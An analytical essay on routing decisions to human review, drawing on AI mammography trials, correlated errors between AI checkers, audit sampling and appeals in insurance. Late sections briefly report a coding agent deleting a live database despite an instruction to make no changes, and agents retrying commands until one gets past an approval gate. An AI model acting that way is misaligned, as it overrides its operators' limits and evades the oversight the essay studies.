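The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers because some were not visible at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and nothing suspicious in the other 82. The measure also leaves out slow-growing cancers that radiologists overlook at one screening and find at the next.

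### A router for the second reading

European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system called Transpara determined which mammograms got the second reading. It scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. About 1% of examinations were flagged as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

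The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. The numbers of interval cancers in the table are calculated from the published rates.

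| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Called back without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether cutting the second reading for most women would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

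The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from any due to chance, the 65 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed after the follow-up ended, or never. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement doesn't depend on the fall in interval cancers.

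Finding those cancers early may still help. Most of the additional ones were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Some of these never would, and treating them harms patients without benefit. The increase did not include any of the lowest grade, which is the least likely to progress.

The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from routing, because the radiologists also had the AI's scores and marks. Routing alone might have found fewer cancers than double reading. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. By that estimate, if the trial had chosen at random which 92% of women got a single reader, and had given the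 radiologists no other help, it would have found about 21 fewer cancers than double reading. An insurer whose router selects claims without showing handlers what looks wrong shouldn't expect them to find more errors than before.

### Decision referral in Germany

Decision referral applies the old reject option to mammograms. The AI classifies the examinations it is confident about, whether normal or suspicious, and leaves the uncertain ones to a radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated this on past examinations from the German screening programme. The table shows the results at two sites that had supplied no training data.

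| | Share of cancers found | Share of healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but more accurate on the cases it was confident about, so letting the AI decide those cases and a radiologist decide the rest did better than either alone. The AI could have cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist.

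The simulation left out interval cancers, so 100% in the table means every cancer that two radiologists had found together. Longer follow-up can greatly lower the measured share of cancers found. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) followed women in England's screening services for 39 months, and the first radiologist to read their mammograms had found only 43.7% of the cancers. The two screening programmes differ in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from which cancers each study counted.

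Leibig and colleagues' simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification. Most of the evidence on AI in screening comes from simulations like this. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of ways to use AI, 11 of which simulated its effect on past cases.

The German PRAIM study tested a version of decision referral in practice, with radiologists still reading every image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Vara employed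 some of the researchers and had funded the earlier simulation.

In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, or 48%, compared with 100% in the simulation. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that those cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist may have flagged some of them anyway. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

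### Radiologists who chose their cases

PRAIM was observational. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and an examination was counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The AI group therefore had more women who were unlikely to have cancer. MASAI avoided this because a computer assigned women to the groups, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read.

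Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the selection with overlap weighting. They estimated the chance that an examination would be read with AI, given the radiologists involved and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then weighted each examination by its estimated chance of being in the other group. Suppose one pair of radiologists used AI for 80 of 100 examinations tagged normal. Each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other 20 gets a weight of 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 16.

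| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Called back, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Called back, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the difference in cancers found, to 17.6%. It also turned a 16% higher rate of calling women back into a slightly lower one, so the recall result depends heavily on the method. Some bias could remain if radiologists also moved the most worrying untagged examinations to their old software. A check that replaced the AI with a placebo found a difference of only 0.8%. A difference near zero is expected if the correction worked, but the margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way. MASAI, a randomised trial, also found more cancers with AI support, which is a better reason to believe that AI support increases detection.

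Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow up PRAIM after two to three years, but do not appear to have published data on interval cancers yet. They estimated that cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, because radiologists found only 20 of the AI group's 1,679 cancers in those examinations. But the estimate leaves out any cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed, just as the insurer's review log leaves out errors in claims nobody read.

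### Cancers with low scores

Lång and colleagues published the scores for the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group.

| AI score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2% | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| 8–9 | 15.9% | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 76.2% | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |

The remaining 0.8% had no score. By this count, the router sent 85% of the cancers to a second radiologist while selecting only 7% of examinations. But the count includes only cancers that radiologists found, and examinations with low scores had one reader instead of two.

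In the Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. If those shares held for the 355 cancers in MASAI's control group, about 270 of them, or 76%, would get the top score.

A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. If a programme tested the upgrade only on cancers its radiologists had found, the upgrade would appear to halve the router's misses. With interval cancers included, and using the same Swedish counts, misses would fall by only about a fifth.

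A high AI score doesn't guarantee that the radiologist looks in the right place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) examined 46 interval cancers. An AI model marked the site of the later cancer in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. These proportions may differ for ordinary mammograms, because tomosynthesis builds a layered image of the breast.

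MASAI's results are somewhat reassuring about the most dangerous misses. The AI group had 38 interval cancers larger than 2 centimetres, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 of the more aggressive types, compared with 59. Sensitivity in extremely dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). These subgroups are small, and the differences in the counts could be due to chance.

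Radiologists with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, than those without it (31 versus 40). This difference too could be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues mention a smaller Spanish study with a similar pattern, but also a retrospective study that didn't find lower AI scores for lobular cancers. Overall detection rose by 29%, so tracking only the total would not have revealed a real decline in this type.

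### The effect of a low-risk label

MASAI's designers showed radiologists the risk scores because they expected low scores to discourage false alarms and high scores to make radiologists look more carefully. But a radiologist who sees "low risk" hundreds of times may stop looking carefully, and in MASAI there was usually no second radiologist reading the same mammogram.

Radiologists did not blindly follow the AI when it gave high scores. Despite the instruction, they called back only 39% of the women whose examinations had the extra-high-risk flag. There is less evidence on how low scores affected radiologists. The trial had no group in which the AI routed examinations but radiologists didn't see the scores, so it can't separate the effect of seeing a low score from the effect of having one reader.

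PRAIM offers a rough comparison, because the software also tagged examinations in the control group without showing the tag to anyone.

| Examinations tagged normal | Tag visible to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women called back | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

When the tag was visible, radiologists found cancer in these examinations at little more than half the rate they did when it was not. The numbers are small enough for this difference to be chance, and it is not adjusted for which radiologists chose to use the AI. If the tag had made radiologists careless, they would normally have called back fewer women, but they called back slightly more. If the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists missed about 16 cancers in the AI group because of it, far fewer than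 the 204 diagnosed after safety-net alerts.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Examinations that the AI tags as normal are probably quicker to read anyway, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

Lång and colleagues warn that good results could themselves make radiologists rely too much on AI over time.

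### What carries over to other uses

MASAI shows that a router can concentrate human effort on a small share of cases without a large rise in misses, but its task was unusually stable. Breast cancer looks much the same from one year to the next, and the trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of the AI. Even so, Transpara gave a score of 1 to 21% of the women in Lång and colleagues' analysis and a score of 10 to 7%, although its developers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. In the study of England's screening services, the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold of Google's AI when it ran live at 12 sites. An insurer's claims change more than mammograms do, because of storms and new policies, so the insurer would have to check its thresholds more often.

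The trial also relied on interval cancers, which come to light without a search because a growing tumour eventually causes symptoms and a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis. Other kinds of error may stay hidden. A family wrongly refused emergency housing may never appeal, and a coding agent may delete a file that nobody opens for a year. An organisation with no equivalent of interval cancers has to look for its misses by reviewing an audit sample, chosen at random from the cases that its router passed.

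Measuring outcomes can also take so long that the software changes in the meantime. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. By then, the Norwegian researchers had a newer version of Transpara to test. PRAIM's software was updated ten times in 20 months, and three of those updates changed the AI models. If a company replaced its claims model twice a year, a five-year trial would produce results for a model it no longer used. MASAI also needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, because these cancers are rare and only 175 occurred in the trial.

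The largest difference is that a radiologist still looked at every image in both MASAI and PRAIM. The Swedish router determined whether an examination got a second reader, while the insurer's router determines whether a claim gets any reader. In the first 39,996 women, radiologists reading alone found 36 of the 244 cancers, and an arrangement like the insurer's would have missed all 36. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, finding one cancer took about four hours of reading at scores of 8 and 9, and about 100 hours at scores of 1 to 7. Before a programme short of radiologists stopped reading the examinations with the lowest scores, it would need to know how many interval cancers occurred in that group, which the published scores do not show.

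## How high-impact errors go unreviewed, and the safeguards

Some of the 30 high-impact errors that reach the insurer's customers each month have low risk scores because the decision system was confidently wrong. Others can reach customers because of how the insurer set up the overall process, and a more accurate score would not stop those.

### Decisions that bypass the router

A router can only select from the decisions that reach it. Companies often exempt some kinds of decisions to save money or avoid delays, as Claude Code does with edits to project files. The router's recall then overstates the share of all errors it catches.

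TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and many other types of transaction from its automatic monitoring for money laundering. From January 2018 to April 2024, this left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank's alerts could not have revealed the gap, because excluded transactions never raised any. Executives had ordered that the bank's budget not grow from year to year, even as its profits and risks did. The bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion.

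An exemption can also reward a good record. Many US health insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Some waive this for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF points out that the insurer's published approval rate then leaves out those doctors. The home insurer might similarly pay a trusted plumber's bills without checking them. It would then stop collecting evidence about the plumber, so it might not notice if the bills later became less reliable.

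The insurer can find such gaps by comparing the number of decisions in its payment and letter systems with the number the router scored. If those systems show 112,000 decisions in a month and the router scored 100,000, then 12,000 bypassed the router. The insurer could give each exemption an owner and an expiry date, and review a random 1% of exempt decisions. That would take 120 reviews a month, or $2,400 at $20 each. Reviewing decisions after payment would preserve the speed the exemption was meant to provide, but would catch some mistakes too late.

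### Blind spots that two checks share

The insurer could add a second router to catch errors the first one misses. As with two reviewers, two routers that each miss 20% of errors will both miss 4% of them if they fail independently and 20% if they always miss the same ones.

Most pairs probably fall somewhere in between. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from earlier research on software failures to study AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. Applied to two checks, it is:

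P(both miss) = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

Here *b* and *t* are the chances that the first and second check miss a particular error. The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for one check also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 80% of errors are easy and each check misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each check misses 80% of those. Each check misses 20% of errors on average, but both miss the same 13%, more than three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent, and nearly all of these shared misses are hard errors.

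Two checks can make the same errors even if they work differently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two decision models with three language models on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. One of the decision models was Jev, which Agent Approve uses in its approval gate. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). If the errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

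They then simulated a cascade, in which the decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. But on seven of the nine data sets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

Some of the shared "errors" may be differences of opinion. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions that the models' instructions left out. The overlap could be smaller for questions of fact, such as whether a pipe burst overnight.

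Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models that are accurate or that share a developer or underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If the insurer upgrades both its decision system and its router, it may make fewer errors, but the router may miss a larger share of them.

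Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing a checker's miss rate on the AI system's own errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. Suppose senior handlers write some wrong refusals and the router misses 20% of them, but it misses 60% of the decision system's own wrong refusals. The ratio is then 3; a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. The insurer must find the system's own errors without the router's help, or it will leave out the ones the router misses. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of error and again whenever either model changes.

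A second router is more likely to help if it uses different information or a different method. An ordinary program could compare the date on each refusal with the dates of the customer's policy, and it would not misread a document the way a language model might. But it would catch only the errors that someone wrote it to catch. If the insurer's written instructions misstate what the policy covers, every check based on those instructions will miss the mistake.

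Using several models can also help, though less than it would if their errors were independent. Ghanem cites an experiment by Javier Ron and colleagues in which taking the majority answer from three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, by Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and colleagues, combining five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

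The main drawback is more false alarms. The insurer's present router flags 3,200 correct decisions a month. If a second router independently flagged as many, and a person reviewed every claim that either one flagged, there would be about 6,300 false alarms a month, more than the review budget.

A human reviewer can also adopt the system's mistakes. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on legal judgments. When the AI was wrong, people judged more accurately before they saw its answer than after. When it was right, seeing its answer before judging seemed to help in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second, larger one. The insurer could therefore hide the proposed decision from the first handler as well as the second until each has recorded a view. Each claim would take longer, so this may be practical only for the most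 serious ones.

### New kinds of claim

A router that learned from past claims can fail when the claims change. At TD Bank, the monitoring rules stayed essentially the same from 2014 until late 2022. During that time, the bank introduced services such as Zelle, which lets people send money to each other, without making sure its monitoring covered them. According to a Justice Department court document, the bank left its system outdated despite repeated warnings and rapid growth in its business and risks.

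The number of flagged claims is a poor warning sign, because a router that can't detect a new problem won't flag more claims when the problem appears. The insurer should watch for changes in the mix of claims and for a rise in errors among randomly reviewed ones. It can also have people review every claim of a new kind until it has enough results to test the router. If a new landslide policy brought in 200 claims a month, reviewing all of them for three months would take 600 reviews, or 4% of the review budget for that period. This works for a product launch, which the insurer knows about in advance, but a new building material or a supplier's update to the claims model is easier to overlook.

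Growth in the number of claims can also weaken review, even if the kinds of claims stay the same. With 130,000 claims a month instead of 100,000, the insurer's 5,000 reviews would cover 3.8% of claims instead of 5%. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that when the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays a shortage by only 2.6 years. Slowing that growth can delay the shortage much longer, but an insurer might have to leave some decisions to people or take on fewer customers.

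### Small errors that add up

Because the insurer applies the cost rule to one claim at a time, it can miss an error that affects thousands of people slightly. Suppose its system misreads a clause and underpays 600 customers a month by $15 each. A review costs $20 and corrects the error 80% of the time, so on average it saves the customer only $12. No single claim is worth reviewing for that customer's sake alone, even if the insurer knows the payment is wrong. Over a year, though, 7,200 customers would lose $108,000 in total. A reviewer could find the misread clause by spending two hours, at a cost of about $120, on a group of these claims.

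Small harms can also fall mainly on one group. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) covers 1.5 million privately insured Americans. Insurers denied claims for 2.11% of preventive services among patients with household incomes below $30,000, compared with 1.02% among those with incomes of $100,000 or more. The poorest group still had 43% higher odds of a denial after adjustment for the service, the area and the insurer. The study did not establish which denials were wrong, and some resulted from doctors' billing errors. But a reviewer reading one denial at a time could not notice the difference between groups.

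*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital algorithm that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it recommended fewer resources for them than for equally sick white patients. Each recommendation might have looked reasonable on its own, but someone who saw enough of them together would notice the bias.

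A person therefore needs to review patterns as well as individual claims. Each month, an analyst could compare refusal rates, average payments and successful appeals by clause, product and area. This takes time and will produce some false leads. If the analyst makes 200 comparisons and investigates any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 10 will look suspicious even if nothing is wrong. The insurer may also lack the income or ethnicity data needed to compare groups.

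### Adapting to what passes

People and AI agents can learn what gets past a router without intending to evade it. If claims under $1,000 are paid faster, a helpful employee may tell customers to submit the hotel bill and the furniture bill separately. An agent blocked by a gate may try other commands until one works. Rao and Callison-Burch note that developers also use language models' scores to train other models. If the scoring model overlooks some kind of mistake, training can reward that mistake as correct work. Some people also evade checks on purpose, and they have good reason to do so where monitoring is weakest.

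An unusually large number of cases just below a threshold is one sign that people may be avoiding review. If the insurer receives three times as many claims for $900 to $1,000 as for $1,000 to $1,100, people may be splitting larger claims. The insurer could add up all claims from the same incident before applying the threshold, though this would sometimes combine unrelated claims. It could also review some small claims at random, so that nobody can be sure a small claim will go unread, but some honest customers would then wait longer for small payments.

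### Rules that override the score

The insurer can require review of the most serious decisions, regardless of the router's score. Ghanem proposes choosing which kinds of decisions need this by how severe the harm would be, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is for review, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. A person would have to approve any action that could do severe or irreversible harm, as long as there was time to review it properly. In software, this would include changes to login or encryption code. An AI system could still sort security alerts by itself, because a bad ranking does limited harm and is easy to correct. Ghanem would always leave some decisions to people, such as turning off a safeguard or changing which actions need approval. Ghanem made this proposal for software security and did not test it in an experiment.

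The insurer's list for mandatory review might include refusing emergency housing, cancelling a policy and accusing a customer of fraud. The rules should depend on what the decision would do, not on how the system classified the claim. If the system labels a refusal of emergency housing as a dispute over hotel receipts, a rule based on that label won't send the refusal to a reviewer. Mandatory review also takes up time on many correct decisions, and if the list grows too long, handlers may start to approve everything on it by habit.

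A delay can help when an action would otherwise be irreversible. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five criteria and describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. The data was recoverable because the platform had saved an earlier copy. A company can get the same protection by keeping deleted files for 30 days. The insurer could wait two days before canceling a policy and tell the customer why it plans to cancel.

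The delay is useful only if somebody can object before it ends. Otherwise the same error takes effect two days later. The delay also postpones every correct decision in the category, and a family without a home may need temporary accommodation while it waits.

The insurer could also stop a whole type of decision after repeated warnings. Claude Code and Codex both do this after three refusals in a row, but that rule wouldn't suit the insurer because its router flags 5% of claims, so three flags in a row would happen by chance about 12 times a month. A better trigger would be a sudden increase within one category. If the router normally flags 5 of every 100 refusals under the fire clause, 20 in the latest 100 would almost certainly not be due to chance. The insurer could hold further refusals under that clause until someone finds the cause.

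Ghanem suggests that a simple program outside the AI system could trigger such a stop, with a named person responsible for its threshold. The organisation should also practise stopping the system and measure how long it takes. There is little published evidence on how often automatic stops prevent serious harm. Even when they work, they delay correct decisions along with wrong ones. They also can't catch errors that produce no warnings.

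### Appeals by the people affected

A customer may know something that neither the decision system nor the router does. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that people review AI decisions mainly on appeal. This takes less expert time than checking every decision, and it avoids cases where a reviewer would make a good decision worse. The person appealing can also supply an unusual fact that the model was never designed to consider. For example, an algorithm that allocates kidneys may consider travel distance, but a human reviewer might still decide that a patient in Hawaii deserves an exception.

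A reviewer hearing an appeal could reconsider the whole case or correct only clear errors. Cohen and colleagues think clear-error review may be enough when the AI is more accurate than people at the task, and that questions of fairness may need full reconsideration. One specialist team could hear all appeals about the same system, which would help it spot recurring errors. The researchers acknowledge that little direct evidence compares appeals with other forms of human review.

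Appeals can't catch many errors if few people appeal. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers health plans that Americans buy through HealthCare.gov. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, and customers appealed fewer than 1% of those denials. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, so appeals reversed only about one denial in 1,000.

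Appeals were more common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied prior authorisation requests in 2024, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials. These requests come before treatment, when a patient still needs the care and a doctor may help with the appeal, whereas the HealthCare.gov figures cover bills for care already received.

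A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available, because the original request may have lacked a document. The reversal rate also can't be applied to denials that nobody appealed, since people may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, or the time and money to pursue a weak one.

Some people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace insurance knew they could take a denial to an independent reviewer. Appeals can also cost too much. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which the cost of appealing equalled about half the denied revenue. Cohen and colleagues suggest free assistance for people who would struggle to appeal alone. They also discuss fees to discourage weak appeals, but a fee would deter poor families more than rich ones.

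An organisation can make part of the appeals process automatic. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without a further request. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans, neither of which has automatic independent review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers more careful with the first appeal, although the three programmes also differ in other ways.

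The home insurer could copy this for refusals of emergency housing and include a short appeal form with each letter. Appeals would still come after the refusal, when the family may already have spent its savings on a hotel. And nobody will appeal an error such as an overpayment.

### Splitting the insurer's budget

The insurer can combine several of these safeguards without hiring more reviewers. Suppose it adds a stakes rule requiring review of every refusal of emergency housing when the file shows that the home is uninhabitable. The rule covers 1,500 claims a month, which contain 30 ordinary errors and 30 of the 40 high-impact errors. The insurer sets these claims aside first so that it doesn't review any of them twice. The learned router then chooses 3,000 of the remaining claims, and a computer picks another 500 of the rest at random. Assume that reviewers recognise every error they see.

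| Source of reviews | Reviews | High-impact errors caught | Ordinary errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes rule | 1,500 | 30 | 30 |
| Learned router | 3,000 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Random sample | 500 | 0 | 3 |
| Total with the split budget | 5,000 | 32 | 1,433 |
| Original router alone | 5,000 | 10 | 1,790 |

Overall recall falls from 90% to about 73%, while recall for high-impact errors rises from 25% to 80%. The insurer catches 357 fewer ordinary errors, which cost $200 each ($71,400 in total), but 22 more high-impact errors, which cost $50,000 each ($1.1 million in total). This is worthwhile if a high-impact error does more than about 16 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

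The random sample catches almost no errors. If the router chose those 500 claims for review instead, reviewers might find another 100 ordinary errors, worth about $20,000. The insurer gives up roughly that amount each month to get evidence about claims that neither the rule nor the router selects.

Most of the improvement depends on the stakes rule. The next table shows what would happen if the rule still selected 1,500 claims but those claims contained fewer of the high-impact errors. It assumes that the router always finds a fifth of the high-impact errors the rule misses.

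| High-impact errors covered by the rule | Found by the router | Recall for high-impact errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 40% |
| 0 | 8 | 20% |

If the rule covered none of the high-impact errors, the insurer would do worse than before, because the router would have fewer reviews. The rule needs to cover at least three of the 40 to beat the original 25%. It also has to be narrow. If it took 3,000 claims to cover the same 30 errors, the router would have only 1,500 reviews left and would find fewer ordinary errors.

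The insurer can't tell from its existing records which row of the table describes its rule. It would probably base the rule on the 13 high-impact errors it knows about, 10 from reviews and 3 from appeals. Such a rule could cover all 13 and still miss most of the other 27.

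## Estimating how many high-impact errors were missed

The insurer knows about 13 high-impact errors a month and has no direct way to count the rest. The simplest way to estimate them is to audit a random sample of the claims that the router passed. With the original router, the 95,000 passed claims contain 30 high-impact errors, a number the insurer doesn't know.

Suppose a computer draws 1,000 of these claims and the reviewers recognise every error they see. Each high-impact error has a 1,000 in 95,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the 30 is:

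(1 − 1,000/95,000)³⁰ ≈ 0.73

About 73% of such audits would therefore find no high-impact errors. Finding none still puts an upper limit on the number missed. If a share *p* of the passed claims are high-impact errors, the chance that *n* random claims include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. If an audit of 1,000 claims finds none, the limit is therefore 0.3% of the 95,000 passed claims, or 285 errors, with 95% confidence. Since the router caught 10 that month, its recall for high-impact errors could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%.

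Finding an error doesn't help much either. Each audited claim represents 95 passed claims, so one high-impact error in the sample gives an estimate of 95. About 23% of audits produce that estimate, and another 4% produce an estimate of 190 or more. The estimates average 30 over many audits, but no single audit can produce one close to 30.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30 errors, the insurer must audit about 9,000 decisions, from solving (1 − *n*/95,000)³⁰ = 0.05. That is nearly twice the monthly review budget and would cost $180,000 at $20 a review. If reviewers recognise only 80% of high-impact errors, the upper limit on such errors after 1,000 audits that find none rises from 285 to about 356.

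### Auditing some categories more heavily

The insurer can audit the types of decision with the highest stakes at a higher rate, then weight the results back as it does with training data:

estimated misses = Σ (passed claims in group × errors found ÷ claims audited)

Suppose, as before, that all 30 errors are among 3,000 refusals like claim B, the refusal of emergency housing. The table shows a typical result if the insurer uses 600 of its 1,000 audits on that group.

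| Group | Passed claims | Audited | High-impact errors found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals like claim B | 3,000 | 600 | 6 | 30 |
| All other claims | 92,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The audit is now almost certain to find at least one error, and fewer than 300 audits of these refusals would give a 95% chance of finding one. If it finds six, the 95% confidence interval for the first group is about 11 to 65 errors. The insurer learns more about emergency housing but less about everything else. Even if 400 audits in the second group find no errors, that group could still contain up to 690.

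Repeating the audit for six months would narrow both ranges, as long as the claims and the software stayed the same. If auditors found 36 errors in the first group, its range would be about 21 to 42 errors a month. If they still found none in the second group, its upper limit would fall to 115 a month.

The method requires every passed claim to have a known chance of audit, and it works well only if the insurer has guessed correctly where the errors are. If only 10 of the 30 missed errors were among refusals like claim B, the audit would typically find two of them. It would also have a 92% chance of finding none of the other 20, so the insurer would probably report about 10 misses instead of 30.

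*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) studies a refinement that also samples likely errors more often within each group. In one test, on a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, the method estimated the error rate with 100 labels as precisely as random sampling would with about 900. It did less well on a smaller set of digits, where sampling likely errors more often without using groups was more precise.

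The insurer shouldn't use the router's risk score to choose which passed claims to favour in the audit. The high-impact errors among these claims got low scores, so the audit would rarely select them. The amount and type of claim are better guides. High-impact errors occur in about 0.03% of passed claims, which makes them much rarer than the errors in these tests, so the gain could be quite different.

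### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when they must hand over every document relevant to a case. Software helps choose which documents people read, and both sides want evidence that few relevant ones remain unread. The elusion test takes a random sample of the unread documents. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For the insurer's high-impact errors, the formulas are:

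elusion = missed errors ÷ passed claims = 30 ÷ 95,000 ≈ 0.03%

recall = errors found ÷ (errors found + elusion × passed claims) = 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 25%

When errors are rare, elusion is low whether the router is good or bad. Here it was 0.03%, and it would have been only 0.04% if the router had caught none of the 40 high-impact errors. The insurer therefore needs to convert elusion, and both ends of its confidence interval, to recall.

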